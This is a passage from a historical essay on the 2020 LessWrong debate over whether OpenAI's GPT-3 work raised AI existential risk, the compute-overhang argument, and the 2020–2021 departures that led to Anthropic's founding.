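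## The forum debate over GPT-3 and OpenAI's net effect, August 2020

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. The two models had nearly the same design, but GPT-3 could often perform a new task after being given a few examples in its prompt, and users soon got it to write small working apps from short descriptions. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and gave selected users access through an online interface.

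GPT-3 was the best evidence so far for the scaling hypothesis, the idea that existing kinds of neural network would become generally intelligent if developers made them large enough and trained them on enough data. If this was right, AGI might need a lot of money and computing power but few new discoveries, which Hoffman had thought unlikely in 2017.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI employee, writes in *What just happened?* (2026), his critical history of alignment research, that Dario Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. One of Amodei's arguments for scaling was that alignment researchers needed stronger models to study.

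### Shimi's question

On 11 August 2020 Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, asked on LessWrong, "Is OpenAI increasing the existential risks related to AI?" Friends interested in AI safety had been asking him this, usually after talking about GPT-3. He had found one earlier post about the question, from three years before, and wondered whether the community had failed to debate it. He offered three arguments on each side to start the discussion.

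| OpenAI is increasing the risk | OpenAI is not increasing the risk |
|---|---|
| It does far more capabilities research than safety research | It has an excellent safety team |
| It advances the state of the art in capabilities | It restricts access to its models |
| Its results draw people into capabilities research, out of wonder or fear of unemployment | Its results show AI's dangers and draw people into safety research |

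OpenAI had released the whole of GPT-2 nine months earlier, which already weakened the point about access. Shimi also counted GPT-3's publicity both for and against OpenAI, without estimating how many people it drew into safety and how many into capabilities. Bostrom assumed equal numbers in his 2015 case for adding people to both fields, but a spectacular product might well attract many more people to capabilities.

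One reader thought the community had already discussed OpenAI well when it launched, thanks to Alexander and Hoffman. Shimi asked for a summary because the ideas were spread over several posts, but the reader declined to write one.

### The choice of baseline

Vaniver, a LessWrong user who had worked at MIRI and knew people at OpenAI, objected that "increasing" requires a baseline. Someone who asks whether MIRI reduces the risk from AI could likewise be comparing the real world with one where its employees vanish, one where it collapses and they find other jobs, or one where another organisation absorbs it. They could also be asking what MIRI would do with a little more or less money. The answers may differ. For example, firing any current employee might make things worse even if nobody else was worth hiring.

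Shimi then chose for comparison a world in which OpenAI did not exist but its researchers did. He thought this world might be better if scaling was dangerous and most of the safety team could find funding elsewhere, but worse if someone less concerned about alignment would have pursued scaling anyway.

This baseline doesn't specify what happens to OpenAI's money. Microsoft had promised the company a billion dollars the year before, and that money might have gone to other labs along with the researchers or stayed out of AI altogether. The invented figures below show how much the answer depends on where the money goes.

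| World | Capabilities work per year | Safety work per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI exists | 10 | 2 |
| No OpenAI, and its staff do similar work at other labs | 8 | 1 |
| No OpenAI, and its money never enters AI | 3 | 1 |

Suppose one unit of safety work makes up for three units of capabilities work. If OpenAI's staff would otherwise work elsewhere, it adds two units of capabilities work and one of safety, which does slightly more good than harm. If its money would otherwise never enter AI, it adds seven units of capabilities work and one of safety, which is clearly harmful. Two people could therefore agree about what OpenAI does and how valuable safety research is, but disagree about whether OpenAI is harmful because they make different assumptions about where its staff and money would otherwise go.

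The money mattered more in 2020 than at the start. The 2015 defence, that AI research lacked talent rather than funds, is much weaker if progress comes from buying more computing power.

Advice to OpenAI also has to account for what would happen if OpenAI didn't follow it. Vaniver had imagined two researchers named after characters in the Mega Man video games: Dr. Light, whose research makes the world safer, and Dr. Wily, whose research makes it more dangerous. Another commenter pointed out that if OpenAI hired Light instead of Wily, Wily would do the same research for a competitor, perhaps with more resources. Light would probably have worked on safety anyway, with slightly less money. So the change would look good for OpenAI but might achieve very little.

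### Vaniver and Pace on OpenAI's record

Vaniver also doubted that people could settle the question in public. Someone who thinks OpenAI is dangerous wants to change its behaviour as well as find out the truth, and may choose words that will persuade the company over those that would settle the question fastest. The people who know most are close to the company and have reason to be careful. Vaniver wrote that it might be very easy to name three OpenAI researchers who were lowering the risk, but very difficult to name three who were raising it. Naming the latter would have social consequences and might put them in danger.

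Indirect effects are also hard to predict. If OpenAI went on to build beneficial AI, and DeepMind alone would have failed, then DeepMind would have made the world safer by prompting the creation of a competitor. Vaniver therefore preferred to judge narrower questions, such as whether widespread access to AI is good, rather than OpenAI as a whole.

Vaniver thought OpenAI had improved by that narrower test. It now emphasised spreading the benefits of AI instead of access to it. The "Open" in its name no longer really fit, which Vaniver considered good for safety, as Alexander presumably would have in 2015. Vaniver believed that OpenAI had a larger share of its technical staff working on risk than DeepMind did, though a smaller share than MIRI, and did not know whether OpenAI's share was large enough.

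Vaniver thought OpenAI's main influence was on the people it hired. Some researchers care about solving technical problems and not much about which ones, so an employer can redirect them. Many also get their views on AI policy from whoever they have lunch with. Vaniver concluded that people who took safety seriously should consider working there, especially on teams that clearly reduced risk.

Shimi called this influence on colleagues probably the clearest point in OpenAI's favour, but asked how large a part safety played in its culture. This was a good question, because Karen Hao had reported six months earlier that the company had become fiercely competitive. Colleagues may make a cautious recruit more competitive as easily as they make an ambitious one more cautious.

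Ben Pace was more worried about speed. OpenAI seemed to him to be trying to reach AGI as fast as possible, by a different route from DeepMind's, so he thought it was probably bringing AGI closer. He knew of arguments for wanting AGI sooner but was not convinced by them. He also expected to disagree substantially with OpenAI's decision-makers about alignment, and thought this alone was enough to make him pessimistic.

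Yet OpenAI's release practices and profit cap had raised his opinion of it considerably. He thought they went against the company's short-term interest for the good of humanity, and they made him feel "pretty cooperative" toward it. He was also grateful for its support of safety researchers such as Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, who he thought would probably have had less help elsewhere.

Pace's reasoning about trust is sensible, since outsiders can usually learn more from a sacrifice than from a mission statement. But they learn less if the company can undo it later, and OpenAI abandoned its profit cap in 2025. Pace himself said his opinion was not very robust. Shimi suggested it might depend on whether OpenAI's leaders always considered safety before approving new capabilities research. Pace thought this was too optimistic. He wanted to know whether the leaders could disagree openly with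 one another, how much internal politics there was, and how far some of them could act alone.

### The argument from overhang

Other readers defended GPT-3, arguing that it reduced the overhang of unused computing power that Bostrom had written about. Large companies could already afford much bigger models than anyone had trained. One commenter wrote that if scaling existing models could be dangerous at a cost far below tens of billions of dollars, the danger was like uranium already lying around, which OpenAI was refining "in microgram quantities".

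On this view, the worst course would be to solve all the hard research problems first and leave scaling until last, because the final step to superhuman AI would then be trivial. Scaling early might bring AGI slightly closer, but it would let people see what was coming. Further improvements would then need research and thought, which take longer than increasing spending.

Shimi asked what would happen if OpenAI reached AGI during the speed-up. Using up the overhang makes later progress smoother only if bigger models stop bringing large gains before AGI arrives, and he saw no sign of that. The commenter he was answering agreed, but thought OpenAI unlikely to be first to AGI. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a rival that copied OpenAI's approach could also reach AGI during the speed-up.

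Participants also disagreed about how much difference OpenAI had made. One reader noted that Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft one with 17 billion, apparently to test some software. The reader argued that ordinary competition would push such companies toward larger models, so OpenAI had gained "at best a handful of years". Shimi cited Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who thought nobody else with the money to pay for scaling believed in it enough to do so.

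Another commenter added that an idea can be affordable for years before anyone tries it. Many companies could have trained large image-recognition networks long before 2012, but researchers did so only once the hardware cost about $1,000. Losing even a few years matters a lot to someone who believes that alignment will take longer to solve than AI.

### How the overhang argument has aged

The argument was still in circulation in February 2023, when the AI safety company Conjecture rejected it, along with other reasons for advancing capabilities to help alignment, in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. Conjecture argued that anyone who sees a serious risk of catastrophe should find speeding up AGI obviously bad, and that exceptions need far better evidence than people usually demand.

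A defender replied on the LessWrong copy of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that nobody in the debate thought faster progress was uniformly good. It left less time for alignment research but also "lessens overhangs", and both effects had to count. Another commenter gave rough numbers for this tradeoff. If AI became a year more advanced today, dangerous AI might arrive only half a year sooner, because building hardware and training people take time regardless. Researchers would lose a year now but gain half a year later, when they would have more powerful systems to study. The two would cancel out if the later time were twice as valuable, and the speed-up would be worth having if it were four times as valuable.

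That commenter still thought faster progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, while Conjecture's side put the change nearer GPT-2. A defender and a critic of the overhang argument therefore both placed the turning point close to the models Shimi's friends had been worrying about. They differed more about what would have happened otherwise. The critics thought GPT-2 and GPT-3 had drawn the whole field into scaling when it might have taken a safer path.

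*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 essay, examines the same reasoning as an objection to pausing AI development. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at ten points of capability. If it gains one point a year, people have ten years to learn from steadily better systems. If a pause instead holds it at zero for nine years and it gains all ten points in the tenth, people learn almost nothing until it is too late.

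The essay questions whether the jump would be that large. During a pause, companies would invest less in chips, research and training software, and fewer people would enter the field, so the overhang would be smaller when the pause ended. Even someone who expects the most useful alignment work to happen in the last couple of years before superintelligence should fear the overhang only if AI would use it up within months, or a year at most.

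If GPT-3's success persuaded companies to buy more chips, OpenAI was adding to the stock it was supposed to be using up. One defender of the overhang argument conceded in 2026 that this sort of effect could undermine it.

Ngo, who had voted against Shimi's question when he first read it, argues more broadly that people in AI safety each chose an input to AI progress that they wanted to speed up and assumed that another would stay scarce. Once they had done this for algorithms, investment and public understanding, hardly anything was left to slow progress later. Hardware supply was the best remaining candidate, but AI investment made up 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Ngo also recalls Altman telling him in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would relieve a compute overhang. He later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip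 factories.

Some readers of *What just happened?* agreed with him on this point but not on others. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and disputed much of the post, said the overhang arguments seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Another reader, who had once found them extremely convincing, now doubted that delaying the boom in language models by four years would have made later progress much faster.

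Defenders accepted that early scaling brings AGI sooner, but replied that their argument had never been about the date. They argued that early scaling also means fewer chips exist when AI becomes dangerous, so the last and most important stage goes more slowly. They thought this would hold even if AI systems were improving their own software. A critic answered that the last stage now seemed likely to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware spending, so the attempt to use up the overhang was about as badly timed as possible.

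The 2020 version was reasonable about the hardware that already existed, and GPT-3 cost very little by the standards of a large technology company. But it did not account for how success would change the budget. Spending on AI has since far exceeded the tens of billions at which the commenter who made the uranium comparison drew the line. Shimi's doubt has held up better, because AI progress has not levelled off since he raised it.

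### The change of title

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, told Shimi that his question read as though he were asking whether everyone at OpenAI was "a moral monster", and called it needlessly aggressive. Shimi replied that he meant to ask about the consequences of OpenAI's work, not to accuse anyone. Shah suggested wordings that would "build in a presumption of good intentions", unless Shimi wanted to challenge that presumption. Shimi soon took the first of them and changed the title to "Will OpenAI's work unintentionally increase existential risks related to AI?"

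Some readers preferred the original. One argued that an organisation can increase the risk even if not everyone in it is a monster, and that people on LessWrong should be able to ask whether someone is causing harm without seeming to call them evil. The reader added that some people really are evil, and that asking such questions is how to find out. Shah could believe that the forum should work that way but did not think it did, and asked, "Is this the battle you choose to fight?"

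A more precise objection was that the new title excluded risks OpenAI might be taking knowingly. When Shah asked for an example, a reader described someone who feared that the wrong people would use killer drones to wipe out a tenth of humanity. That person might rush to build AI first and knowingly accept a slightly higher chance of extinction. Suppose the rush adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction and takes 20 points off the chance of the drone attack. It would then add an expected loss of 0.1% of humanity and prevent an expected loss of 2%. That trade could look excellent to someone who counts only people now alive and horrifying to someone who also counts all future generations.

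Shah accepted the example but thought it unlikely. He would have been extremely surprised to learn that OpenAI's leaders believed they were raising existential risk overall. A reader who disliked the new title expected them to believe that speeding up AGI made things worse in some possible worlds but better on balance. Shimi did not count that as intentionally increasing the risk.

The new title suits the racing and diversion charges, because a lab can speed up AI or draw money away from alignment while meaning well. It is a poor fit for the misrepresentation charge, at least when that charge questions whether a lab's concern for safety is sincere. Nobody stopped readers from making this charge, and several defended their right to. But anyone with a harsher question would have noticed that Shimi, who had asked only about consequences, still had to reassure people about his motives before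 the discussion could go on.

After Amodei, Olah and Jack Clark left OpenAI, someone returned to the thread and asked several respondents whether the departures had changed their minds. The commenter who had made the uranium comparison replied that the news was worrying but they knew far too little about the decision to say more.

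## The departures from OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic, 2020–2021

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he and Sutskever had together set the company's research direction. OpenAI (2020) wrote that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project, which would probably involve less product development and more research.

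The notice was cordial, with Altman looking forward to a collaborative relationship with the new group. Earlier that month, Amodei had told a staff meeting that they all wanted safe AGI and that it was up to everyone in the field to work together. OpenAI also put Mira Murati, who had helped to launch its paid interface to GPT-3, in charge of research, products and partnerships. Making AI safer was a key part of her new role, so one executive was now responsible for both safety and commercial work.

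More people left than the notice suggested. Readers of the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, which began as a link to the notice, pieced together a list. Jack Clark, the policy director, and Chris Olah, who led research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network), announced on Twitter that they were leaving. Gwern reported that Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann had left too. Judging by their LinkedIn profiles, Daniela Amodei left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February. Paul Christiano, who managed the alignment team, also resigned, but went on to found his own nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center.

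At first, outsiders did not know what most of them were going to do. In a news item preserved in Scene Wiki's *Paul Christiano*, Alexander wrote that most of OpenAI's top alignment researchers had left "en masse for poorly-understood reasons". He believed Amodei was now working with a nonprofit called the Cooperative AI Foundation.

### Anthropic's launch

Anthropic registered in California on 3 February 2021 and announced itself on 28 May, with Dario Amodei as chief executive, Daniela Amodei as president and $124 million from investors. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) found only one publicly listed employee who had not worked at OpenAI. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) reported that the investment was about six and a half times the size of an average first major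 funding round, and that the company had disclosed little about its plans.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to existential-risk groups, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, took part, as did the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss funder of work on long-term risks. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested.

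The sum was four times Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, but only an eighth of what Microsoft had promised OpenAI in 2019. It was also large by the standards of AI safety. A reviewer who assesses alignment organisations for donors estimated that, over roughly the same year, Open Philanthropy gave about $68.5 million to AI work and a fund financed mainly by Tallinn gave another $13.8 million. Anthropic raised about one and a half times their combined total. This doesn't prove that it diverted money from alignment research, since investors hope to get their money back and Schmidt might not have given his to that research anyway.

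In its funding announcement, Anthropic (2021) called itself an AI safety and research company. It planned to make large AI models more reliable, develop tools for understanding them, and use more human feedback in building and deploying them. Dario Amodei said the goal was research that would let the company build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". The funding would pay for research that needed a lot of computing power. The announcement listed GPT-3 and scaling laws among the team's previous work, alongside papers on safety. Scaling laws are formulas for predicting how much a model will improve with more data, computing power and parameters.

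The announcement therefore made clear that Anthropic meant to build frontier systems, so it is hard to argue that the company hid its interest in capabilities at the start. But it also gave anyone who believed the racing charge a reason to object.

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation registered in Delaware. AI Business explained that such a company must tell its stockholders every other year how it is serving the public, but that nobody audits the claim. Anthropic did not announce a profit cap like OpenAI's.

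### The founders' reasons

In 2020 and 2021 the departing staff gave a mild public explanation. They told OpenAI that they wanted to do more research and less product development, and Amodei thanked his colleagues and praised their work. On the day Anthropic launched, *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) reported in the Financial Times that, according to two unnamed people familiar with the split, it had followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment.

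The founders were somewhat more specific the following March. In an interview quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, Dario Amodei said the group had been making a focused bet on "scaling plus safety" inside a larger organisation, and had decided that an organisation built entirely around that bet would be better. He saw scaling as a big part of the path to AGI. On this account, the founders left to combine scaling and safety work under their own control, not to stop making AI more powerful.

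The most hostile account of the departures appeared in Karen Hao's 2025 book on OpenAI. Hao reports that several people who left, including Amodei, had complained to individual board members about Altman. They believed he had let dissenters think they had a say in the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 when he had already decided. The Amodeis described his tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Hao accepts that the dispute was about safety but thinks it was also about power, because Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed.

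According to one of Hao's sources, one reason to leave quickly was that scaling laws implied the cost of training a frontier model would keep rising, so a group that waited too long could no longer afford to compete. "We're on a clock, you know?" the source said. If this recollection is accurate, the founders expected from the beginning to compete at the frontier.

Christiano left because he wanted to return to theoretical work on alignment. He said he would probably have left sooner if another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, had not departed and left him managing the team. He was reluctant to speak for the others who left, but he later wrote that many safety-minded people at OpenAI had resisted decisions that sped up AI, and that this was related to many of the departures, though not directly to his.

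These accounts are largely compatible. Amodei seems to have both wanted to train bigger models and objected to selling access to them. But the claim that the founders left because OpenAI was neglecting safety comes mostly from later statements and unnamed sources. The founders did not say so publicly when they left, perhaps because they still hoped to cooperate with OpenAI.

### How LessWrong read the departures

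One reader of the LessWrong thread took the news about Amodei, Olah and Clark as evidence that OpenAI's effect on AI risk was worse than they had thought, and was waiting to see what Christiano and his team would do. When Christiano's resignation became public, the reader wondered what alignment research OpenAI had left and whether it would influence the company's work on AGI. Someone replied that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, had recently joined to lead the team.

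That was the only explicit change of opinion in the thread. Most of the other comments were about who had left and where they might be going. The inference was reasonable but modest. Ben Pace had said in August 2020 that he was grateful to OpenAI for supporting Christiano and Olah. Both had since left, so one of the better arguments in OpenAI's favour was now much weaker.

The departures were weaker evidence about OpenAI's intentions, since Christiano's reasons were largely personal and nobody outside knew Amodei's. They were also not plainly bad to someone who thought OpenAI was moving too fast, because losing Amodei and several of the engineers behind GPT-3 might have slowed it down. The effect on the overall pace of AI depended on what they did next. Someone later added to the thread that about 90% of the people it discussed were working at Anthropic.

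### Hilton's count of the alignment team

People came to describe the split as OpenAI's safety staff leaving to start Anthropic. At the end of 2021, the donor reviewer wrote that people from OpenAI's safety team had founded Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher, challenged this description in 2022. He said that, apart from interpretability, OpenAI's main alignment group at the time of the split was a seven-person team called Reflection, and that four of its members were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic.

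One reader thought this was probably true but misleading. He understood that a substantial group of people had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety but worked outside safety research, including in engineering. They had disagreed strongly with the leadership, mainly about safety. He had heard that Amodei took two of OpenAI's four best engineers with him, and believed that others then left because they were less hopeful about doing safety research there without Amodei. Some joined Anthropic, some went to Redwood Research, a new alignment nonprofit, and some worked independently.

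Another reader listed the people involved. The table combines that list with Hilton's count.

| Part of OpenAI at the end of 2020 | What happened by 2022 |
|---|---|
| Reflection, the alignment team (seven people) | Four stayed, none joined Anthropic, and Christiano, its leader, founded a nonprofit |
| Interpretability | Olah, its head, joined Anthropic |
| Executives who oversaw or guided safety work | Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic |
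| Policy | Clark, Askell and Danny Hernandez joined Anthropic |
| GPT-3 engineering and research on scaling laws | Brown, McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, a consultant, joined Anthropic |
| Other technical safety work | Henighan joined Anthropic |

The second reader warned that the list relied partly on LinkedIn, didn't explain why anyone had left, and covered departures much better than new arrivals. OpenAI had since hired Leike, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, all of whom cared about alignment. Hilton accepted the general point and added a note that his figure was not meant to give a complete picture of the split.

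He also estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI were doing alignment research in 2022. The first reader guessed the equivalent of about ten full-time researchers, because he classed WebGPT and InstructGPT as mainly capabilities research. WebGPT taught a language model to use a web browser, and InstructGPT used human feedback to train a model to follow instructions. A defender of InstructGPT replied that several of its researchers cared a great deal about safety, whatever the project's overall effect. Estimates of how much safety staff OpenAI had lost or replaced therefore depended partly on whether training a model to follow instructions counts as alignment research.

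The claim that safety staff left OpenAI en masse is wrong about the alignment team but mostly right about the senior people who wanted OpenAI to take safety seriously. Hilton was correcting a misconception about OpenAI, but his count also weakens a common defence of Anthropic. If almost nobody came from the alignment team and several founders had worked on GPT-3 and scaling, Anthropic began with at least as much expertise in making models larger as in aligning them.

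Dario Amodei's career fits both descriptions. According to his LinkedIn profile, he led OpenAI's safety team from 2016 to 2018, then directed the company's research until he left. When someone later wrote that Anthropic's founders had led safety and policy at OpenAI, a critic called this misleading because it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and a defender replied that the statement was still true.

### What people wrote about Anthropic in 2021

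Few written doubts about Anthropic itself survive from 2021. From the day it launched, critics could have objected that it added another competitor and that its founders had led the scaling of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Similar arguments had already been made against OpenAI, but those who wrote about Anthropic's launch mostly mentioned these facts with approval.

The investor Matt Clifford wrote in *TiB 167*, that week's issue of his newsletter, that people had almost come to assume that a start-up could not compete with DeepMind and OpenAI on AGI. He found it "fascinating" to see a new company with comparable ambitions, and he thought the founders' work on GPT-3 gave them a deep understanding of the problem of making sense of such models. Neither the new competition nor the founders' record on scaling seemed to worry him.

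In December, the donor reviewer, often critical of other organisations, called Anthropic "highly safety aligned". The reviewer did not expect it to need donations but thought it could be a good place to work. Anthropic's first paper had appeared one day too late for the review, so this praise rested on the founders' reputation. A critic recalled in 2025 that leading figures in the community had also encouraged engineers to apply.

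Even Yudkowsky was fairly kind. In November, MIRI (2021) published a chat about AGI that he had held with invited guests in early September. He wrote in a preface that at least some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to him the sort who "would rather coordinate than destroy the world", but he was more pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread further.

That remark bears on the objection about competition. In the 2013 race model, a split in a leading lab can be especially dangerous because the two resulting labs are close in capability. Suppose a lab with a capability of 0.8 leads a rival at 0.5, then divides into labs with capabilities of 0.75 and 0.7. The lead falls from 0.3 to 0.05, and at full enmity the risk of disaster rises from 70% to 95%. If enmity were only 0.05, however, the leader could still maintain complete safety. Someone who trusted the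 labs to cooperate could therefore welcome Anthropic without rejecting the model.

Some evidence supported such trust. Altman and Amodei had both promised to cooperate, and according to Semafor's *AI industry's tight-knit leadership class reinforced*, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was an early investor in Anthropic, which would have given him a reason to want a rival to do well. But relations with OpenAI were worse than they looked. Hao reports that Amodei regularly used the phrases "unlike Sam" and "unlike OpenAI" in company meetings.

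Some people did have doubts in private. Tallinn recalled in 2025 that he had discussed the investment with Soares and Yudkowsky around the time he made it, and that he had hesitated because he might appear to approve of Anthropic. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, said he had turned down a chance to invest because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought increased existential risk. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Both recollections are specific, and Tallinn's doesn't flatter him, so they are probably reliable about these two men, but they are much weaker evidence that doubts were common.

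Anthropic's ties to its possible critics may explain some of the silence. Moskovitz funded both Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei and, according to the critic who wrote in 2025, had advised Moskovitz to invest. The donor reviewer observed in December 2021 that almost everyone capable of assessing Open Philanthropy had taken its money or might want to, which made independent evaluation difficult. Anyone who criticised Anthropic risked offending some of the same people. The company also had no product yet and had said little about its work, so there was not much to criticise.

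Criticism became much easier to find after ChatGPT. In 2023 Anthropic published its views on AI safety and released its chatbot, Claude. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* had recently heard from an employee that the company wanted to stay close to the most capable labs without leading them, so that it could do relevant research without making the race worse. The commenter found this plausibly reasonable, but thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up AI by racing each other, and felt "quite scared" about it.

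Another LessWrong writer wrote that Moskovitz was among those who had believed Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. When this writer asked Anthropic employees about it, some said it had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been the general strategy for a time. The 2021 launch announcement made no such promise. Investors may have heard something different in private, and a misunderstanding on that point would matter more to the misrepresentation charge than anything Anthropic published that year.

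### Hao's account of Amodei and scaling

Hao's book gave the critics more material. She traces Amodei's interest in language models to safety research. In 2017 one of his teams was training AI to follow human preferences, beginning with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model capable enough for people to discuss their values with it. GPT-1 was too weak for this, so he and Alec Radford, who had built it, trained larger versions until they had GPT-2.

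Amodei came to believe that scaling up language models might be the fastest route to AGI. This posed a problem for him because he had helped warn the public about GPT-2. According to Hao, he argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but delay releasing the results, to give it time to make the models safe before others caught up. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all 10,000 of the chips that Microsoft was about to supply, at a time when people considered a model large if it used a few dozen. Some colleagues thought scaling gradually would be more careful and scientific. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman backed Amodei, each for his own reasons.

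Scaling also helped OpenAI secure Microsoft's 2019 investment. Hao writes that Bill Gates was the last important sceptic at Microsoft and cared little for OpenAI's work on games and robots. He wanted a system that could read books and help with research. In April 2019, a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 persuaded him just enough for the deal to go ahead.

Amodei's plan resembles the alternative to open publication that Alexander preferred in 2015, in which a careful developer would keep its lead and use the time for safety. The plan required OpenAI to keep its lead and hold back its models, but it did neither. OpenAI published the design of GPT-3 and sold access to the model within months. Hao reports that GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into large language models and drew interest from Google, Facebook and several Chinese companies, though most of their executives did not commit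 fully until after ChatGPT.

### The 2025 essay and the replies to it

In a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a critic drew on Hao's account to argue that Anthropic's founders had been "moderate accelerationists" from the start, meaning that they sped up AI while believing they were making it safer. The critic thought they had done the most harm by scaling GPT so quickly and then by founding a competitor, and that each of these had lost so much time that nothing else they did could make up for it.

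The essay disputed three justifications for scaling. The first was that someone else would have done it soon. The critic replied that Google, the most obvious candidate, held back until it was alarmed by ChatGPT, and that Chinese companies would not have spent so much on an unproven idea. The second was that OpenAI could scale first and then make the models safe. The critic answered that OpenAI's publications alerted competitors every time, and that most of the resulting safety work was superficial. The third was the overhang argument, which the critic rejected, arguing that buying more chips leads manufacturers to make more.

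The essay also described how people worried about AI supported DeepMind, then distrusted it and supported OpenAI, then distrusted OpenAI and supported Anthropic. Each time, the founders recruited people who cared about safety, and the company came to depend on a large technology firm. This is probably the critic's best argument, since it doesn't depend on anyone having acted in bad faith. By 2021 the community had seen at least one such cycle, and its funders could have asked what would make the next company different.

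The critic acknowledged that the essay was one-sided, and one of its two main accusations is better supported than the other. Hao's reporting is fairly good evidence that GPT-3 came sooner because of Amodei, though Microsoft and Nvidia had already trained models with billions of parameters. The evidence that founding Anthropic sped up AI is weaker. Most of the essay's examples of the company competing on capabilities date from 2023 or later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT without Amodei. They may show that Anthropic became the competitor sceptics would have feared, but not that its existence made much difference in 2021.

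Tallinn replied in the comments. He corrected the essay's statement that Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had been among the first investors. Bankman-Fried came in later, and Anthropic named him as the leader of its second major round. Tallinn accepted that it was fair to ask why somebody worried about AI would invest in it, and gave three reasons:

- Well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found it elsewhere.
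- His donations grow with his wealth.
- AI safety needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is also when shares in AI companies are likely to be worth most.

The last two reasons amount to a hedge. If AI stalls, Tallinn loses money that safety research does not urgently need, and if AI takes off, he has more to give. He admitted that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the money might come too late if AI arrived very soon.

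The whole defence depends on the first reason, because the investment would be a poor hedge if it made the disaster more likely. Tallinn was confident that the founders could have raised as much from ordinary investors, perhaps on better terms, and thought they had chosen him and Moskovitz to keep the profit motive out of the early company. Anj Midha, another early investor, remembers it differently. He said in an interview, summarised in Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, that 21 of 22 venture capital firms turned Anthropic down because they did not know what GPT-3 was. Both men have reasons to tell the story their way. If Midha is right, money from people worried about AI may have mattered a good deal in getting Anthropic started on the scale it did.

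Tallinn granted that investors of this kind might have helped Anthropic recruit. The critic thought the community should have agreed not to help another AGI company get started, but conceded that the community would then have lost its influence over Anthropic and any profits from investing. Tallinn had tried to imagine a world in which he had declined to invest, and did not find it obviously better.

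Another reader thought the critic cared too much about speed. This reader argued that if everyone worried about AI refused to work on capabilities, the delay would be small and the main effect would be to leave that work to people who were not worried. Christiano had said something similar to Hoffman in 2017. The argument is stronger if cautious people are easy to replace, but Hao's account suggests that Amodei, at least, was not easy to replace.

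An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 rejected the essay more flatly. They still believed, as they had when they joined, that the company was an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well. They wrote that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on Anthropic, but said they had no time for a detailed response. They also disagreed with the essay about whether Anthropic had published important safety research and whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. Before joining, they had begun writing down conditions under which they would resign, and had resolved not to count their pay or pledged donations as reasons to stay. Most employees do less to guard against bias, but this employee's confidence rested partly on information they could not share.

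## The dispute over criticising OpenAI in public, autumn 2021

In 2021, during a Twitter argument about how much respect billionaires deserve, Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He had Musk in mind. He believed the launch had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" that existed before 2015 among people working toward AGI. He added that nobody involved had done anything else of comparable importance, so the rest of what they did with their lives was "a rounding error".

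One reader assumed he was at least half joking, but his last remark follows from his arithmetic. If OpenAI's launch raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, the expected death toll among the eight billion people now alive would be 80 million. The benefit of cheaper rockets is small by comparison. The same arithmetic would make OpenAI's founders great benefactors if they had lowered the risk by a point, so the verdict depends on whether they raised or lowered it. A LessWrong reader noted that Musk and Altman would probably agree that AI mattered more than their other work, since that belief was why they had started OpenAI.

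### What Yudkowsky and MIRI had written before

MIRI's December 2015 announcement contained nothing like this. Soares had written that he was excited to see OpenAI join the field. MIRI's newsletter, reprinted by the Future of Life Institute as *Why MIRI matters and other MIRI news*, reported the launch neutrally and linked to an explanation of OpenAI's plans by Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher. Soares corrected his post in November 2021, within weeks of the dispute over Yudkowsky's remarks, and MIRI released Yudkowsky's September chat about AGI the same month. MIRI seems to have decided to be franker, although Soares explained only that his old sentence was misleading.

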